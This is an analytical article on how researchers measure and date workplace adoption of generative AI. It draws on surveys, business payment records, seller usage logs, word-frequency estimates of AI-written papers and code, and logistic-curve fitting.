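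Since August 2025 the RPS has also shown respondents the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they do with generative AI. In the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick and his coauthors report that the share of workers using it reaches half in only 40% of occupations and fewer than 3% of tasks. Among medical secretaries and administrative assistants, 16.8% use it, although a common measure of what AI could do for each job predicts 61%. The economists point to privacy rules and the consequences of errors in this kind of work. The same concerns kept the accounting firm from using its tool on tax letters, and more practice with prompts wouldn't remove them.

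Learning seems to account for some of the delay. Workers who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks than newer users doing similar work. But those who started early may have been keener to use it.

It is less clear whether existing users are using generative AI more heavily. In Gallup's data, daily users rose from 19% of all users in 2023 to 30% in August 2026. In the RPS they made up about 29% in both November 2024 and November 2025. The share of work hours in which people used generative AI rose from 4.1% in the third quarter of 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. For those who had used it in the previous week, that works out to an increase from about 5.8 to 6.4 hours in a 40-hour week. Most of the growth in hours therefore came from new users.

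AI use may be growing faster outside work than at work. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports polling by Epoch AI and Ipsos in which the share of all adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. Gallup's figure for daily use among employees rose only from 13% to 16% between February and August. Anyone who dates routine use at work from polls of the general public will probably mistake personal use for work use.

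### Memory and pressure

All these figures rely on people remembering what they did and being willing to admit it. Last week is easy to remember. Gallup's "a few times a year" is harder to judge, because some people will forget an occasional query and others will count one from the year before.

To help respondents, Suh and Oh first asked for their actual working hours, excluding breaks, then for their main tasks from a list suited to their occupation, and only then how generative AI had changed the time each task took. About half of users reported little or no change. However, nobody timed the tasks, and the developers in METR's first trial were wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down, even when asked right after doing the work.

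Workers' willingness to admit using AI has probably changed over time. When many employers restricted ChatGPT in 2023, workers had a reason to hide their use. They were perhaps more likely to hide it from an interviewer in person than on a web form, so the European figure might be a little too low. Now workers are often under pressure to say they use AI. Gallup found that, in organisations that have adopted AI, employees who strongly agree that their manager supports its use are 1.7 times as likely to report using it a few times a week or more. Some of that gap may come from staff overstating their use to please their managers.

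If workers hid their use early on, adoption curves start too low and climb too steeply, and the dates read from them are too late. If one user in five had hidden their use in Gallup's 2023 survey, for example, the true rate would have been about 26% rather than the reported 21%. At the average pace of the next two years, Gallup would have recorded 26% about half a year after workers reached it.

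## Records of payments, usage and AI-written text

Someone who hid their use of ChatGPT in 2023 may still have left evidence of it. If they expensed a subscription, the company's card statement lists the payment. OpenAI logged their messages. If they published what ChatGPT wrote, the text may contain words that ChatGPT uses unusually often. This evidence doesn't depend on anyone's memory or honesty, but it covers some kinds of use much better than others.

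### Payments

Ramp processes card payments, invoices and bank transfers for more than 85,000 American businesses. Its software reads the merchant's name and the line items on receipts and bills, and a business counts as an adopter in any month it pays any amount for an AI product. In September 2026, 55.9% of the businesses were adopters, up 12.1 percentage points in a year.

Under this rule, a 500-person firm counts as an adopter once one employee expenses a $30 seat. The rule could also miss firms that pay a year in advance during the months between payments, since Ramp doesn't mention spreading annual payments over later months when it describes its method. If the accounting firm had bought its ten seats that way in June 2024, it might have counted as an adopter in June, dropped out in July and reappeared a year later, though the date of its first payment would still be right.

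The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes a jump in Ramp's adoption rate in the months after ChatGPT's launch and a steady rise since, though the series has had pauses. The share of firms paying OpenAI surged in early 2023 and kept rising through most of 2025 before levelling off. Anthropic's share grew from 2024 and accelerated in early 2026. By September 2026, 43.8% of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. Since only 55.9% paid for any AI, at least half of those firms must have paid both companies. A levelling-off at one seller is therefore poor evidence that firms have stopped adopting AI.

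The FRED Blog also writes that more than half of all businesses paid for AI, but the figure covers only Ramp's customers. Ramp (2025) acknowledges that firms that chose its AI-oriented platform may be more likely to buy AI, but adds that the index may be too low because it misses free tools and employees' personal accounts. The index also misses AI that comes with other software. If the accounting firm's tax package adds a chatbot at no extra charge, the bill doesn't change and the index doesn't count the firm as an adopter.

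Half of the small businesses on Ramp paid for AI in September 2026, while about 23% of businesses with fewer than 50 employees told the Census Bureau that they used it. Ramp's figure leaves out free use, so it should be the lower of the two. Ramp attributes the gap to surveys undercounting AI use. But its customers are probably unusual, and the two sources may define small businesses differently.

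The sample has also grown quickly, from about 30,000 businesses in spring 2025. If 65% of those earlier customers now paid for AI and 51% of the newer ones did, the index would be about 56%, although adoption among the earlier customers had risen much further. Anyone dating adoption from the slope of the index should therefore check whether it covers the same firms throughout.

Payments also measure how intensively a firm uses AI, which varies greatly between firms. The table gives monthly AI spending per employee at firms that pay for AI, and the staff time that money would buy at the accounting firm's rate of $60 an hour.

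| Firms paying for AI, September 2026 | Spending per employee | Equivalent staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Median firm | $15.70 | 16 minutes |
| Median of the top 10% | $813.43 | 14 hours |
| Median of the top 1% | $9,567.53 | 160 hours |

The median firm spends about $15 per employee, half the price of a $30 seat, so a ten-person firm might have five seats. The top 1% of firms spend roughly as much on AI as on a full-time employee at $60 an hour. Some of them are probably software companies that pay for models inside the products they sell, so much of their use would be by customers.

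Between August and September, the share of firms paying for AI rose by less than one percentage point, so a chart of adopters would not show most of the growth in spending. Spending per employee rose by 6.5% at the median paying firm and by nearly 12% among the top 1%.

Spending and token use can also grow at quite different rates. Among businesses that track token costs with Ramp's tool, spending rose 8.9% in the four weeks to 23 October 2026, while token use rose 37.1%. The average price of a million tokens from OpenAI and Anthropic had fallen from $0.76 to $0.56.

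### Usage logs from OpenAI

Sellers' logs are the most detailed evidence of how much adopters use the tools. Chatterji and colleagues found that use among ChatGPT Enterprise customers grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. About half of the increase came from firms that had adopted by June 2025, whose use quadrupled, and the rest came from newer customers.

A fourfold increase in tokens doesn't necessarily mean four times as much use. The number of tokens is a product:

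tokens = active users × messages per user × tokens per message

If each of these rises by 59%, tokens quadruple. But the last one depends heavily on the model. If OpenAI releases a model that writes answers twice as long, tokens double even if people ask no more questions than before.

Use also accelerated in early 2026 among all customers, regardless of when they had adopted. If firms mainly needed time to learn, those that bought in early 2024 should have accelerated well before those that bought in mid-2025. The simultaneous rise points to a shared cause, such as better models or new features, although longer answers would also produce this pattern.

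The logs also show who uses the tool. Chatterji and colleagues looked at 1,764 organisations six months after each adopted it. At the average firm, managers and directors made up about 24% of weekly users and early-career workers about 7%, but the early-career users sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at their firm. Engineers and other technical staff made up about 11% of users, and finance and accounting staff about 5%. The researchers didn't know how many people each firm employed in each role, so the 5% could be most of a small finance department or a few people in a large one.

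By the six-month mark, users already relied on the tool for a wide range of tasks. In a given week, more than half used it for documentation or technical writing, and nearly half for technical digital work. Many also used it for financial and tax tasks, but these made up relatively few messages. Most staff at a firm like the accounting firm could therefore be asking the tool occasional tax questions long before it became a regular part of tax work.

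These customers are much larger than most firms. Among US public companies, the median adopter had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for the median non-adopter. The adoption data start in January 2024, four months after ChatGPT Enterprise went on sale. They include the date each later customer opened its workspace, but not how its staff had been using personal accounts.

### When agents do the work

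Counting users has become less informative as agents have spread. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which people also use to draft documents and analyse data, in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026). Its weekly users increased more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. In the four weeks to 11 June, 17.3% of people on OpenAI's Business and Enterprise plans used Codex, but it generated 63.3% of the output tokens on those plans.

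That means the average Codex user generated roughly ten times as many tokens with Codex as the average person in the group generated with ChatGPT. If everyone had kept using ChatGPT as before, adding Codex would have multiplied the group's tokens by 2.7 with no new users.

A few heavy users can also make a change in working habits seem more complete than it is. Together, engineers in the group generated 88.3% of their tokens with Codex, but the average engineer generated only 26.8% of theirs that way. Engineers had moved to agents by June 2026 if judged by the combined share, but most had not if judged by the average.

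At OpenAI, engineers were generating more than half of their tokens with Codex by January 2026, when legal and recruiting staff hardly used it. Those departments reached about 20% by early April and about 75% within another month, during a company-wide push that included training sessions. Employees had unlimited access to the same models throughout, so the delay probably had more to do with training and improvements to the Codex app than with the models.

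Johnston and colleagues also used AI to estimate how long each request would have taken an experienced person. The share of individual Codex users who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. This fits METR's estimate that in about February 2026 models first succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person a full day. But the figures measure what people asked for, not whether Codex succeeded, and they come from a small sample of personal accounts.

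Message counts can fall even as people hand over more work. In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) reports that the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so took a single prompt. Measured by messages, someone who switched from chat to Claude Code would seem to have cut their use by 92%.

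Token counts have the opposite problem, because agents can produce more than anyone reads. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that the company's non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. The most useful figure for dating routine use would be the number of days a week on which someone relies on the tool's output, which neither message counts nor token counts measure.

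### What people use the tools for

In Microsoft's *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify a sample of about 5.5 million sessions with Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. They estimate that 82% to 89% of use was for work, compared with 27% for ChatGPT. In almost a quarter of prompts in February 2026, users asked Copilot to edit text.

Between June and September 2025, requests for information fell from 38% to 33% of Copilot prompts, while requests to refine text rose from under 22% to 28.5%. The researchers interpret this as a sign that Copilot was becoming part of everyday work. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't give the number of prompts. If the total grew by more than about 15% over those months, requests for information increased even though their share fell. The period is also short and falls over the summer, when work may be different.

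Copilot Chat also doesn't cover the use of Copilot inside a document or inbox, such as summarising an email thread in Outlook. The sample excludes schools, universities and customers whose data must stay in the EU. The study is good evidence of what Copilot users did in 2025 and 2026, but it can't show when firms began using it.

A better sign of routine use is that, according to Anthropic's logs, people use Claude differently during the working week. About 35% of conversations were personal on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, counting sessions with Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. Requests for help with business correspondence peaked between 10 and 11 a.m. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US tax deadline, tax conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May, though many of the people asking were presumably doing their own taxes.

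The start of this weekly rhythm would be a good date for routine use among Claude's customers, but it is unknown because Anthropic only recently began sampling conversations every day. Earlier editions of the index each used a seven-day sample. The edition published in January 2026 used one from November 2025, just before the release of Claude Opus 4.5, and the next sample was from February 2026. According to the trade site PPC Land, people collaborated with the model, rather than handing over the task, in 52% of Claude conversations in the November sample and 53% in the February sample. So the change that programmers reported in November hardly affected how people used chat.

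A seller's figures can also stop being comparable over time if it changes how it classifies its data. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business use through its API involved automation. That share later fell sharply, and PPC Land attributes the drop to a change in how Anthropic classified workflows.

The sellers hold all of these data and choose what to publish. Chatterji and colleagues, who were employees or paid contractors of OpenAI, set the total for June 2025 to 1, so the published growth figures don't show how much text customers generated. They also drew a random sample of public-company customers to limit what they disclosed about OpenAI's business. In November 2026, Anthropic's public dashboard was still dated 26 June. Sellers have less reason to publish a fall in use than a rise, although rising payments to them on Ramp suggest that the growth is real.

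### Estimating how much text AI wrote

Researchers can compare writing published before and after ChatGPT's launch. Models use some words much more often than people do, so researchers can estimate what share of thousands of press releases AI wrote, though they can't reliably tell whether it wrote a particular one.

Let q be the share of documents that contain such a word, h the share that would contain it if nobody used AI, and m the share of AI-assisted documents that contain it. If β is the share of documents that people wrote with AI's help, then

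q = (1 − β)h + βm

and solving for β gives

β = (q − h) / (m − h)

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, used changes in word frequency to estimate AI use across about 1.2 million papers. The word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, while the trend from 2018 to 2022 implied 33%. They couldn't observe what share of AI-assisted abstracts contained the word, but it can't be more than 100%. If the other abstracts followed the earlier trend, at least 0.17 / 0.67, or 25%, of that month's abstracts had help from AI.

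This is a weak lower bound, since plenty of AI-assisted abstracts don't contain "these". The researchers therefore used sets of words and counted the documents that contained at least one of them. With a well-chosen set, nearly every AI-assisted paper contains at least one of the words, so m is close to 1 and the lower bound is close to the true share. In simulations, the method came within two percentage points of the right answer. For full papers it gave these results:

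| Period | Papers with signs of AI help |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 19% |
| 2024 | 52% |
| 2025 | 77% |
| December 2025 | 89% |

These figures count a paper if AI helped with any part of it, even if it only corrected the grammar. In random 255-word passages from December 2025, the share was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections. In 2025, it was 72% for papers from countries where most people aren't native English speakers and 37% for those from English-speaking countries. Research groups with the same tools could therefore have started using them for writing at different times, depending on how much help they needed with English.

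Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, applied a related method to writing closer to ordinary office work. They used model-generated examples to estimate directly how AI-written text differs from human text, then estimated the share of sentences that AI had written or substantially changed. The method also attributed a small share of sentences from before ChatGPT to AI, which measures how often it mistakes human writing for AI writing.

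| Kind of text | Before ChatGPT | In 2023 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to the US consumer finance regulator | 1.5% | 15.3% (August) | 17.7% (August 2024) |
| Company press releases on Newswire | 2% to 3% | 24.3% (December) | 23.8% (September 2024) |
| Company press releases on PRNewswire | 2% to 3% | 16.4% (December) | 16.5% (September 2024) |
| Job adverts from small organisations | 0% to 2% | 6% to 10% (July) | Level or slightly lower (October 2023) |

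AI-written text began to rise in complaints and press releases three to four months after ChatGPT's release, and in job adverts after five months, which puts the start of widespread use for these kinds of writing in spring 2023. Among small organisations, AI had written or changed about 14% of the text in job adverts from firms founded after 2015, but only 4% in adverts from firms founded before 1980.

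These are shares of text, not of firms. If AI wrote 24% of the sentences in press releases, about a quarter of companies may have used it to write entire releases, or all of them may have used it for a paragraph or two. The estimate gives a good date for when AI entered this kind of writing, but not for when half of firms had adopted it.

### Why the estimates get worse with time

Liang and colleagues found that AI's share of text levelled off from late 2023, while Holzwarth and colleagues found it rising through 2025. The levelling off may have happened because the companies that wanted AI's help with press releases were all using it by then. It could also be that people became better at editing the output, or that newer models write more like people. Liang and colleagues partly tested the last possibility by repeating the analysis with text from a model released in August 2024, which raised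 the estimates only slightly. They couldn't detect heavily edited AI text, so they suggest treating their figures as a lower bound.

People who write without AI can also pick up the models' habits. If seeing so much AI text had raised the share of unaided abstracts that contain "these" from 33% to 40% by December 2025, the minimum share of abstracts written with AI help would be 0.10 / 0.60, or about 17%, instead of 25%. Other writers deliberately avoid words that people associate with AI, which makes the estimate too low. Holzwarth and colleagues can't tell which effect is stronger, but they expect both to be smaller than the effect of AI editing. Their figures are consistent with a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, in which over 70% of researchers said they used AI to help with writing.

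Both problems grow as people spend more time with AI text. The comparison with human writing depends on a trend that ends in 2022, which is a reasonable guide to how people would have written without AI in 2023 but a doubtful one for 2026. These methods are therefore better at dating the start of AI use than at measuring its current level.

Estimates of the share of abstracts written with AI help vary a lot with the method. A study cited in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) found that at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024 had AI help. Holzwarth and colleagues put the figure at 31%, using a somewhat different collection of papers and a method that goes beyond the gap in word frequency. Depending on the estimate, the date when a quarter of abstracts had AI help could be 2024 or later.

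Different methods can even give different rates of growth. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) used two methods on computer science review papers. The share of content estimated to be AI-written, based on word frequencies, roughly doubled from 12.9% in 2023 to 28.2% in 2025. The share of papers that a commercial detector flagged as AI-written rose almost sixfold over the same period, from 7.4% to 43.3%. A reader who saw only one of these measures could easily misjudge how fast the change was.

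### AI-written code

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions, the self-contained blocks of code from which programmers build software. To get pairs of human and AI functions that did the same job, they took human code, mostly from 2018, had one model describe each function in English, and had a second model write a new function from the description. Given one human and one AI function, the classifier rates the AI function as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time.

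They then applied it to 31 million Python functions that developers contributed to GitHub projects between 2019 and 2024. Among American developers, the share written by AI rose from zero in 2020 to about 30% at the end of 2024, with jumps after the preview release of GitHub Copilot, after ChatGPT and after GPT-4. AI was therefore writing some working code before ChatGPT existed, earlier than in any of the other records. In December 2024 the share was 24.3% in Germany, 21.6% in India and 11.7% in China, though many Chinese programmers use a different site.

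The jumps make the timing fairly convincing, because a gradual change in programmers' style wouldn't coincide with product launches. The estimated share of AI-written code is less certain, because the classifier was trained on functions that AI wrote from scratch, whereas a code completion tool continues what a programmer has already typed, and the programmer may then edit the result. But the 30% estimate is close to what Microsoft and Google have claimed for their own code.

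The study covers only open-source Python, and its data end before Claude Code and similar agents became generally available. It also measures how much developers use AI, but not how useful the resulting code is. Daniotti and colleagues estimate that a developer whose share of AI-written code rises to 30% makes only 2.4% more commits.

### Which records can date the start of use

Researchers need records from before AI use began to date its start. Published text and code go back far enough, and so do payment records if the firm was already a Ramp customer when it first bought AI. AI sellers' logs start only when the product launches, so they show when a customer opened an account but not what its staff used before.

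| Record | Period covered | Start of use | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments through Ramp | Late 2022 to autumn 2026 | First payment, for Ramp's customers | Yes, but the mix of customers changes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise logs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Only the opening of the workspace | Yes, in tokens |
| Codex logs | Mostly August 2025 to June 2026 | Only for Codex | Yes, in users and tokens |
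| Copilot Chat and Claude logs | Short samples, mostly from 2025 and 2026 | No | Mostly changes in the mix of uses |
| Press releases, complaints and job adverts | January 2022 to September 2024 | Yes, to within a few months | Less reliable after 2023 |
| Biomedical papers | 2017 to 2025 | Yes | Yes, with growing uncertainty |
| Python code on GitHub | 2019 to 2024 | Yes | Yes, until agents arrived |

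None of these sources would fully capture the accounting firm's use of AI. OpenAI's logs would not link the junior's personal account to his employer, and payments would begin more than a year after he started using AI. The firm's reminder letters go only to clients, so outside researchers can't check them for the words that models overuse.

The records agree better for firms as a group. Payments for AI on Ramp jumped in the months after ChatGPT's launch, and AI-written sentences became common in press releases and job adverts by mid-2023. The two sources share no data and have different biases, so the first half of 2023 is a fairly safe start date for firms' use of chatbots in writing. The Census Bureau's first figure, from September 2023, showed only 3.7% of businesses using AI, but a company could have used ChatGPT for every press release and still answered no to the Bureau's original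 question.

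## Putting a date on the adoption curve

Firms' use of chatbots for writing can be dated to the first half of 2023, the start of the adoption curve. People who ask when AI arrived at work usually mean a later point, when its use had become common. Researchers can date adoption by when the rate crosses a threshold, by the midpoint of a fitted S-curve, by a change in the trend, or by asking firms when they started. For American businesses alone, these methods give dates from before September 2023 to the end of 2029.

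### Crossing a threshold

The simplest method is to choose a threshold and find when a survey whose question stays the same first records a rate above it. BTOS first recorded AI use above 20% in the two weeks to 17 May 2026, which gives the date for one business in five. But the 20% threshold is arbitrary, and a noisy series can cross the same threshold more than once. The BTOS rate passed 18% in early January 2026, fell to 17.5% four weeks later and passed 18% again in the second half of February.

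Averaging several waves removes much of the noise but gives a later date. A six-wave average includes each of the Bureau's six panels once. That average, calculated from Kent Applied's copy of the Bureau's figures, first exceeds 20% in the wave ending 14 June, four weeks after the single-wave date.

Two articles give different dates for when the share of businesses paying for AI in Ramp's index first passed half. *Business AI adoption crossed 50%* (Bowling, 2026) reported the crossing on 29 April, with the share at 50.4%. Ramp publishes each month's figure in the following month, so Bowling must have been using the figure for March. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* puts the crossing in April. Ramp revises old figures, which may explain the difference. A gap of one month hardly matters here. The bigger mistake is that both articles, like the FRED Blog,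 apply the figure to American businesses in general.

### The midpoint of an S-curve

Using the midpoint of an S-curve avoids an arbitrary threshold but requires a formula for the curve, usually the logistic:

share = K / (1 + exp(−b(t − t0)))

K is the ceiling, t is the time in years, b sets how fast the share climbs, and t0 is the date of the midpoint. When t equals t0, the exponential is 1 and the share is K/2. Rearranging gives

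ln[share / (K − share)] = b(t − t0)

The left side rises linearly with time, so two observations determine b and t0 for a given K. BTOS recorded 17.3% in the two weeks to 16 November 2025 and 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, 0.88 years later. With a ceiling of 100%, the left side rises from −1.564 to −1.120 between those dates, so b is 0.444 / 0.88, or about 0.50 a year. At that rate, rising another 1.120 to reach zero takes 2.2 years, which puts the midpoint in late December 2028.

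With a ceiling of 40%, the left side rises from −0.272 to 0.468. That makes b about 0.84 a year, and the line passes zero in mid-March 2026. Both curves, and those for any ceiling in between, fit the two observations exactly.

| Assumed ceiling | b, per year | Midpoint | Implied rate in October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.84 | March 2026 | 31.5% |
| 60% | 0.61 | May 2027 | 33.7% |
| 80% | 0.54 | April 2028 | 34.6% |
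| 100% | 0.50 | December 2028 | 35.1% |

It will take a long time to collect enough data to tell which ceiling is right. In October 2027, the curves with ceilings of 60% and 100% will be only 1.4 percentage points apart, although their midpoints are 19 months apart.

The waves between those two observations do count against the lowest ceiling. Four-wave averages centred on early December 2025, late April 2026 and mid-September 2026 are 17.5%, 19.9% and 23.9%. The rate rose by 2.4 points in the first 20 weeks and 3.9 points in the next 20. If adoption had passed its midpoint in March, its growth should have been slowing in the second period.

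No logistic curve fits these averages well, whatever its ceiling, because the percentage growth of a logistic curve always falls over time, and here it rose from 14% to 20%. Some of the rise may be noise. It could also come from adding together groups that started at different times, a problem the economist Zvi Griliches dealt with in his 1957 study of how American farmers adopted hybrid corn.

Griliches fitted a separate logistic curve for hybrid corn in each region, with its own ceiling, speed and starting date, which he defined as the point when planting reached 10% of the ceiling. Farmers in Alabama started later than farmers in Iowa mostly because breeders had to develop hybrids for local conditions, and suitable seed reached Alabama years later. A single national curve would have hidden this. The BTOS adoption rate likewise combines industries as different as software and dry cleaning,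 and tasks as different as writing letters and giving tax advice.

Griliches found his ceilings by trying different values until the transformed data lay close to a straight line. This method works well once growth has clearly started to slow, as it had in much of the Corn Belt by the time he was writing, but it doesn't help much with AI in 2026.

### Joining the old question to the new one

Changing the survey question can shift all of these dates. The Bureau's old question, about AI in producing goods or services, gave 3.7% in September 2023 and 10% in early October 2025. If adoption is assumed to level off at 100%, a curve fitted to those two figures reaches its midpoint around the end of 2029, a year later than one fitted to the figures from the broader question. A curve fitted from 3.7% to 24.6% gives May 2028. This is the earliest of the three dates because the calculation counts the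 jump caused by the rewording as growth in adoption.

In *Firms using AI*, Poleg avoids this by plotting the answers to the two questions as separate series. But to find out when one business in ten used AI for any purpose, a reader has to join the two series, because the rate was already 17.3% when the Bureau first asked about it. The table shows three ways of converting the old figures so that 10% becomes 17.3%.

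| Way of joining | Converted rate for September 2023 | When one business in ten used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the old rate by 1.73 | 6.4% | Autumn 2024 |
| Multiply the odds (users divided by non-users) by 1.88 | 6.7% | Between February and September 2024 |
| Add 7.3 points | 11.0% | Before September 2023 |

Adding points implies that the share of firms using AI only outside production didn't change for two years, while use in production nearly tripled. This is hard to believe because Gallup found that the share of employees using AI more than doubled over about the same period. The other two conversions are more plausible, but they depend on the relationship between the two questions staying the same. In Allen's figures, that relationship varied a lot between industries in 2025. If AI spread from professional services to manufacturing, the right multiplier for 2023 was probably lower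 than 1.73.

A conversion borrowed from Europe has already failed once, when the St. Louis Fed economists predicted more than twice the rate measured with the new question.

The two BTOS questions about AI, on current use and on expected use, would also need different conversions. According to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026), current use rose from about 10% to 18% across the break, a factor of 1.8, and expected use rose from about 14% to 21%, a factor of 1.5.

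Whether adoption has sped up since the break depends on whether growth is measured in percentage points or as a percentage. The old rate rose by 3.9 points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, while the new rate has risen at 8.3 points a year, or 49%. Multiplying the old rise by 1.73 gives 6.7 points, which is still below 8.3 and suggests a modest acceleration.

### Looking for a change in trend

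Another method is to find the date when growth changed pace, whatever the level of adoption. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, fitted two connected straight lines to the old BTOS series and had a program choose the best place for the bend, with at least ten observations on either side. The program chose about 25 August 2024, when growth went from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year.

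This method needs a long series in which the question stays the same. It also finds a bend when growth is smooth. If adoption had grown at a constant percentage rate from 3.7% to 10%, it would have risen by about 2.3 percentage points a year in the first half of the period and 3.8 in the second. The two straight lines that best fit this curve would meet near its middle, in about autumn 2024. Poleg's bend is within a month of the middle of the series.

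The change he found is much sharper than a smooth curve would produce, so growth probably sped up. But he calls the date exploratory, because ordinary significance tests are unsuitable when neighbouring observations resemble each other and the program has tried many possible bends.

Goldschlag used the same series and dated the upturn in use to the beginning of 2025. He says that more firms began reporting in August 2024 that they expected to use AI within six months, and that actual use then rose on schedule. Allen saw growth slow in the second quarter of 2025. Each of these dates is defensible, but none of them shows what caused the change.

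BTOS data can't be used to test the best-known turning point, which programmers date to November 2025. Willison notes that the gap in the series includes that autumn's government shutdown as well as the change of question. The rewording would have hidden any jump in adoption that month.

### Asking firms when they started

Researchers could avoid breaks in the series by asking firms when they began using AI. One question in one survey would give the whole curve back to 2022. The questions in BTOS, Eurostat and the surveys of executives are instead about use at the time of the survey.

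The answers would depend on who gives them, and people tend to misplace events in time. At the accounting firm, a partner might remember the invoice from June 2024, the junior would say March 2023, and the accountant might recall the reminder letter she wrote in December 2022. Firms that had tried AI and dropped it might not mention it, and firms that had closed couldn't answer.

Payment records show when firms started paying for AI without relying on memory. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) tracks payments to AI services by Chase's small business customers from 2019 to 2025. In the 2025 cohort of businesses, 10% were paying for AI within six months, while the 2019 cohort took more than six years to reach that level. Both cohorts therefore reached 10% at about the same time. The 2019 cohort took longer largely because there was little AI to buy before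 2023.

A curve of firms that have ever paid for generative AI also reaches any threshold earlier than a curve of firms paying now, and it can't fall when firms stop paying. The "ever used" share in surveys of workers has the same limitations.

### Three plateaus that did not last

Dating adoption with an S-curve requires an estimate of the curve's ceiling, and a levelling-off looks like that ceiling. In 2025 analysts reported three slowdowns in American firms' adoption, and growth later resumed each time.

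Tech.co's *New Research Reveals Corporate AI Adoption May Be Leveling Off* reported a possible plateau after Ramp's index reached 41% in May 2025 and ten months of growth seemed to stop. In June the index fell for the first time. Ramp's economist told The Information that more companies were cancelling chatbot subscriptions, while spending on models through APIs kept rising. Kharazian's *Business AI adoption grew 2% in July* then reported a rise from 41.3% to 43.3%. He had also updated Ramp's method to capture some API spending and new kinds of subscription that the old method missed, which made June's fall smaller.

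Ramp's headlines changed direction again that autumn. *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* reported an adoption rate of 44.8% for October, and a month later *Business AI adoption flatlines* reported 45% for November. The table gives the rates as Ramp or others first reported them.

| Month of payments | Businesses paying for AI | Description at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 41% | Levelling off |
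| July 2025 | 43.3% | Growing again |
| August 2025 | 44.5% | Growing |
| October 2025 | 44.8% | Re-accelerating |
| November 2025 | 45% | Flat |
| December 2025 | 46.6% | |
| March 2026 | 50.4% | Past half |
| July 2026 | 56% | |

Growth slowed that summer and autumn. The adoption rate rose by 1.7 points in the four months to November but by 5.4 points in the next four, so the slowdown was a poor indicator of where adoption would level off. In the November report, Kharazian suggested that the effect of the latest models had faded, and said growth would pick up again if the models improved or if other firms copied what early adopters had learned. He thought both were likely and declined to call the slowdown the end of a bubble.

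The other slowdown appeared in the Census Bureau's data. Apollo's *AI adoption rates starting to decline for larger firms* (2025) charted the average of six BTOS surveys for each size of firm. The post, quoted in beSpacific's *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies*, said the data were starting to show a slowdown at large companies. Kahn (2025) reported in *Is the AI bubble about to burst?* that the adoption rate for firms with more than 250 employees had dropped from 13.5% to about 12% in two months. He noted that this might be a blip, because the share of firms expecting to use AI within six months hadn't fallen.

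Firms of that size make up about 2.2% of BTOS replies, or roughly 440 out of 20,000. With a sample that small, sampling error would typically move the six-survey average by about 0.75 points over two months, so a drop of 1.5 points is only about two standard errors. The chart also showed seven size groups, which made it more likely that at least one would show a large change by chance.

Sampling error probably wasn't the only cause, because the rate for all businesses also fell, from 9.3% in June to 8.4% in July, and then rose to 10% by September. Adoption itself is unlikely to have fallen and recovered that fast. Each survey goes to a different panel of businesses, which may account for much of the movement.

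Willison redrew the chart in November 2026. Use among these large firms had risen from about 30% in February to 40.7% in October, both measured with the broader question. The rise makes a lasting retreat from AI at large firms very unlikely, though it doesn't strictly refute Apollo's claim about AI in producing goods or services, because the Bureau no longer asks about that.

Ramp's index may have paused again, at 56% in July 2026 and 55.9% in September. If that is the ceiling, the midpoint of adoption is the date the index passed 28%, but that date would have to move later if growth resumed, as it has before. One way to check whether the index has reached its ceiling is to look at spending by Ramp's customers, which kept rising when the index fell in June 2025 and also rose between August and September 2026.

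### What firms expected

Firms' own forecasts are another check on a fitted curve. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, compares the share of businesses that expected to use AI within six months with the share using it six months later. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, the two shares were within 2 percentage points of each other on average, with much larger errors in some industries. Firms were over-optimistic at first, then briefly expected too little, and by late 2025 their forecasts were accurate.

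An error of 2 points is large when the adoption rate is 5%. It matters less now, but it still shifts dates by about three months at the 2026 pace under the new question. At the 2025 pace under the old question, it shifted them by about half a year.

The same forecast can look too high or too low depending on the date it is compared with. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that 22% expected to be using it within six months. The rate averaged about 21% between May and July, so firms had slightly overestimated. But a summary of the paper presents 22% as the expected rate for autumn 2026, when the actual rate reached 24.6%. On that reading, the forecast was 2.6 points too low.

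Firms' forecasts can't show which ceiling is right either. By April 2027, the curve with a 40% ceiling will be at 28.3% and the curve with a 100% ceiling at 29.6%, a gap smaller than the average error in those forecasts.

Longer forecasts might be a better guide to the ceiling, but they come from a different kind of survey. Yotzov and colleagues found that 75% of the executives they surveyed expected their firms to be using AI within three years. If 75% is the ceiling by that survey's broad definition of AI, the midpoint is 37.5%. British firms had passed that level before the first survey in early 2025, when 61% already used AI. For BTOS, the same ceiling would put the midpoint in early 2028.

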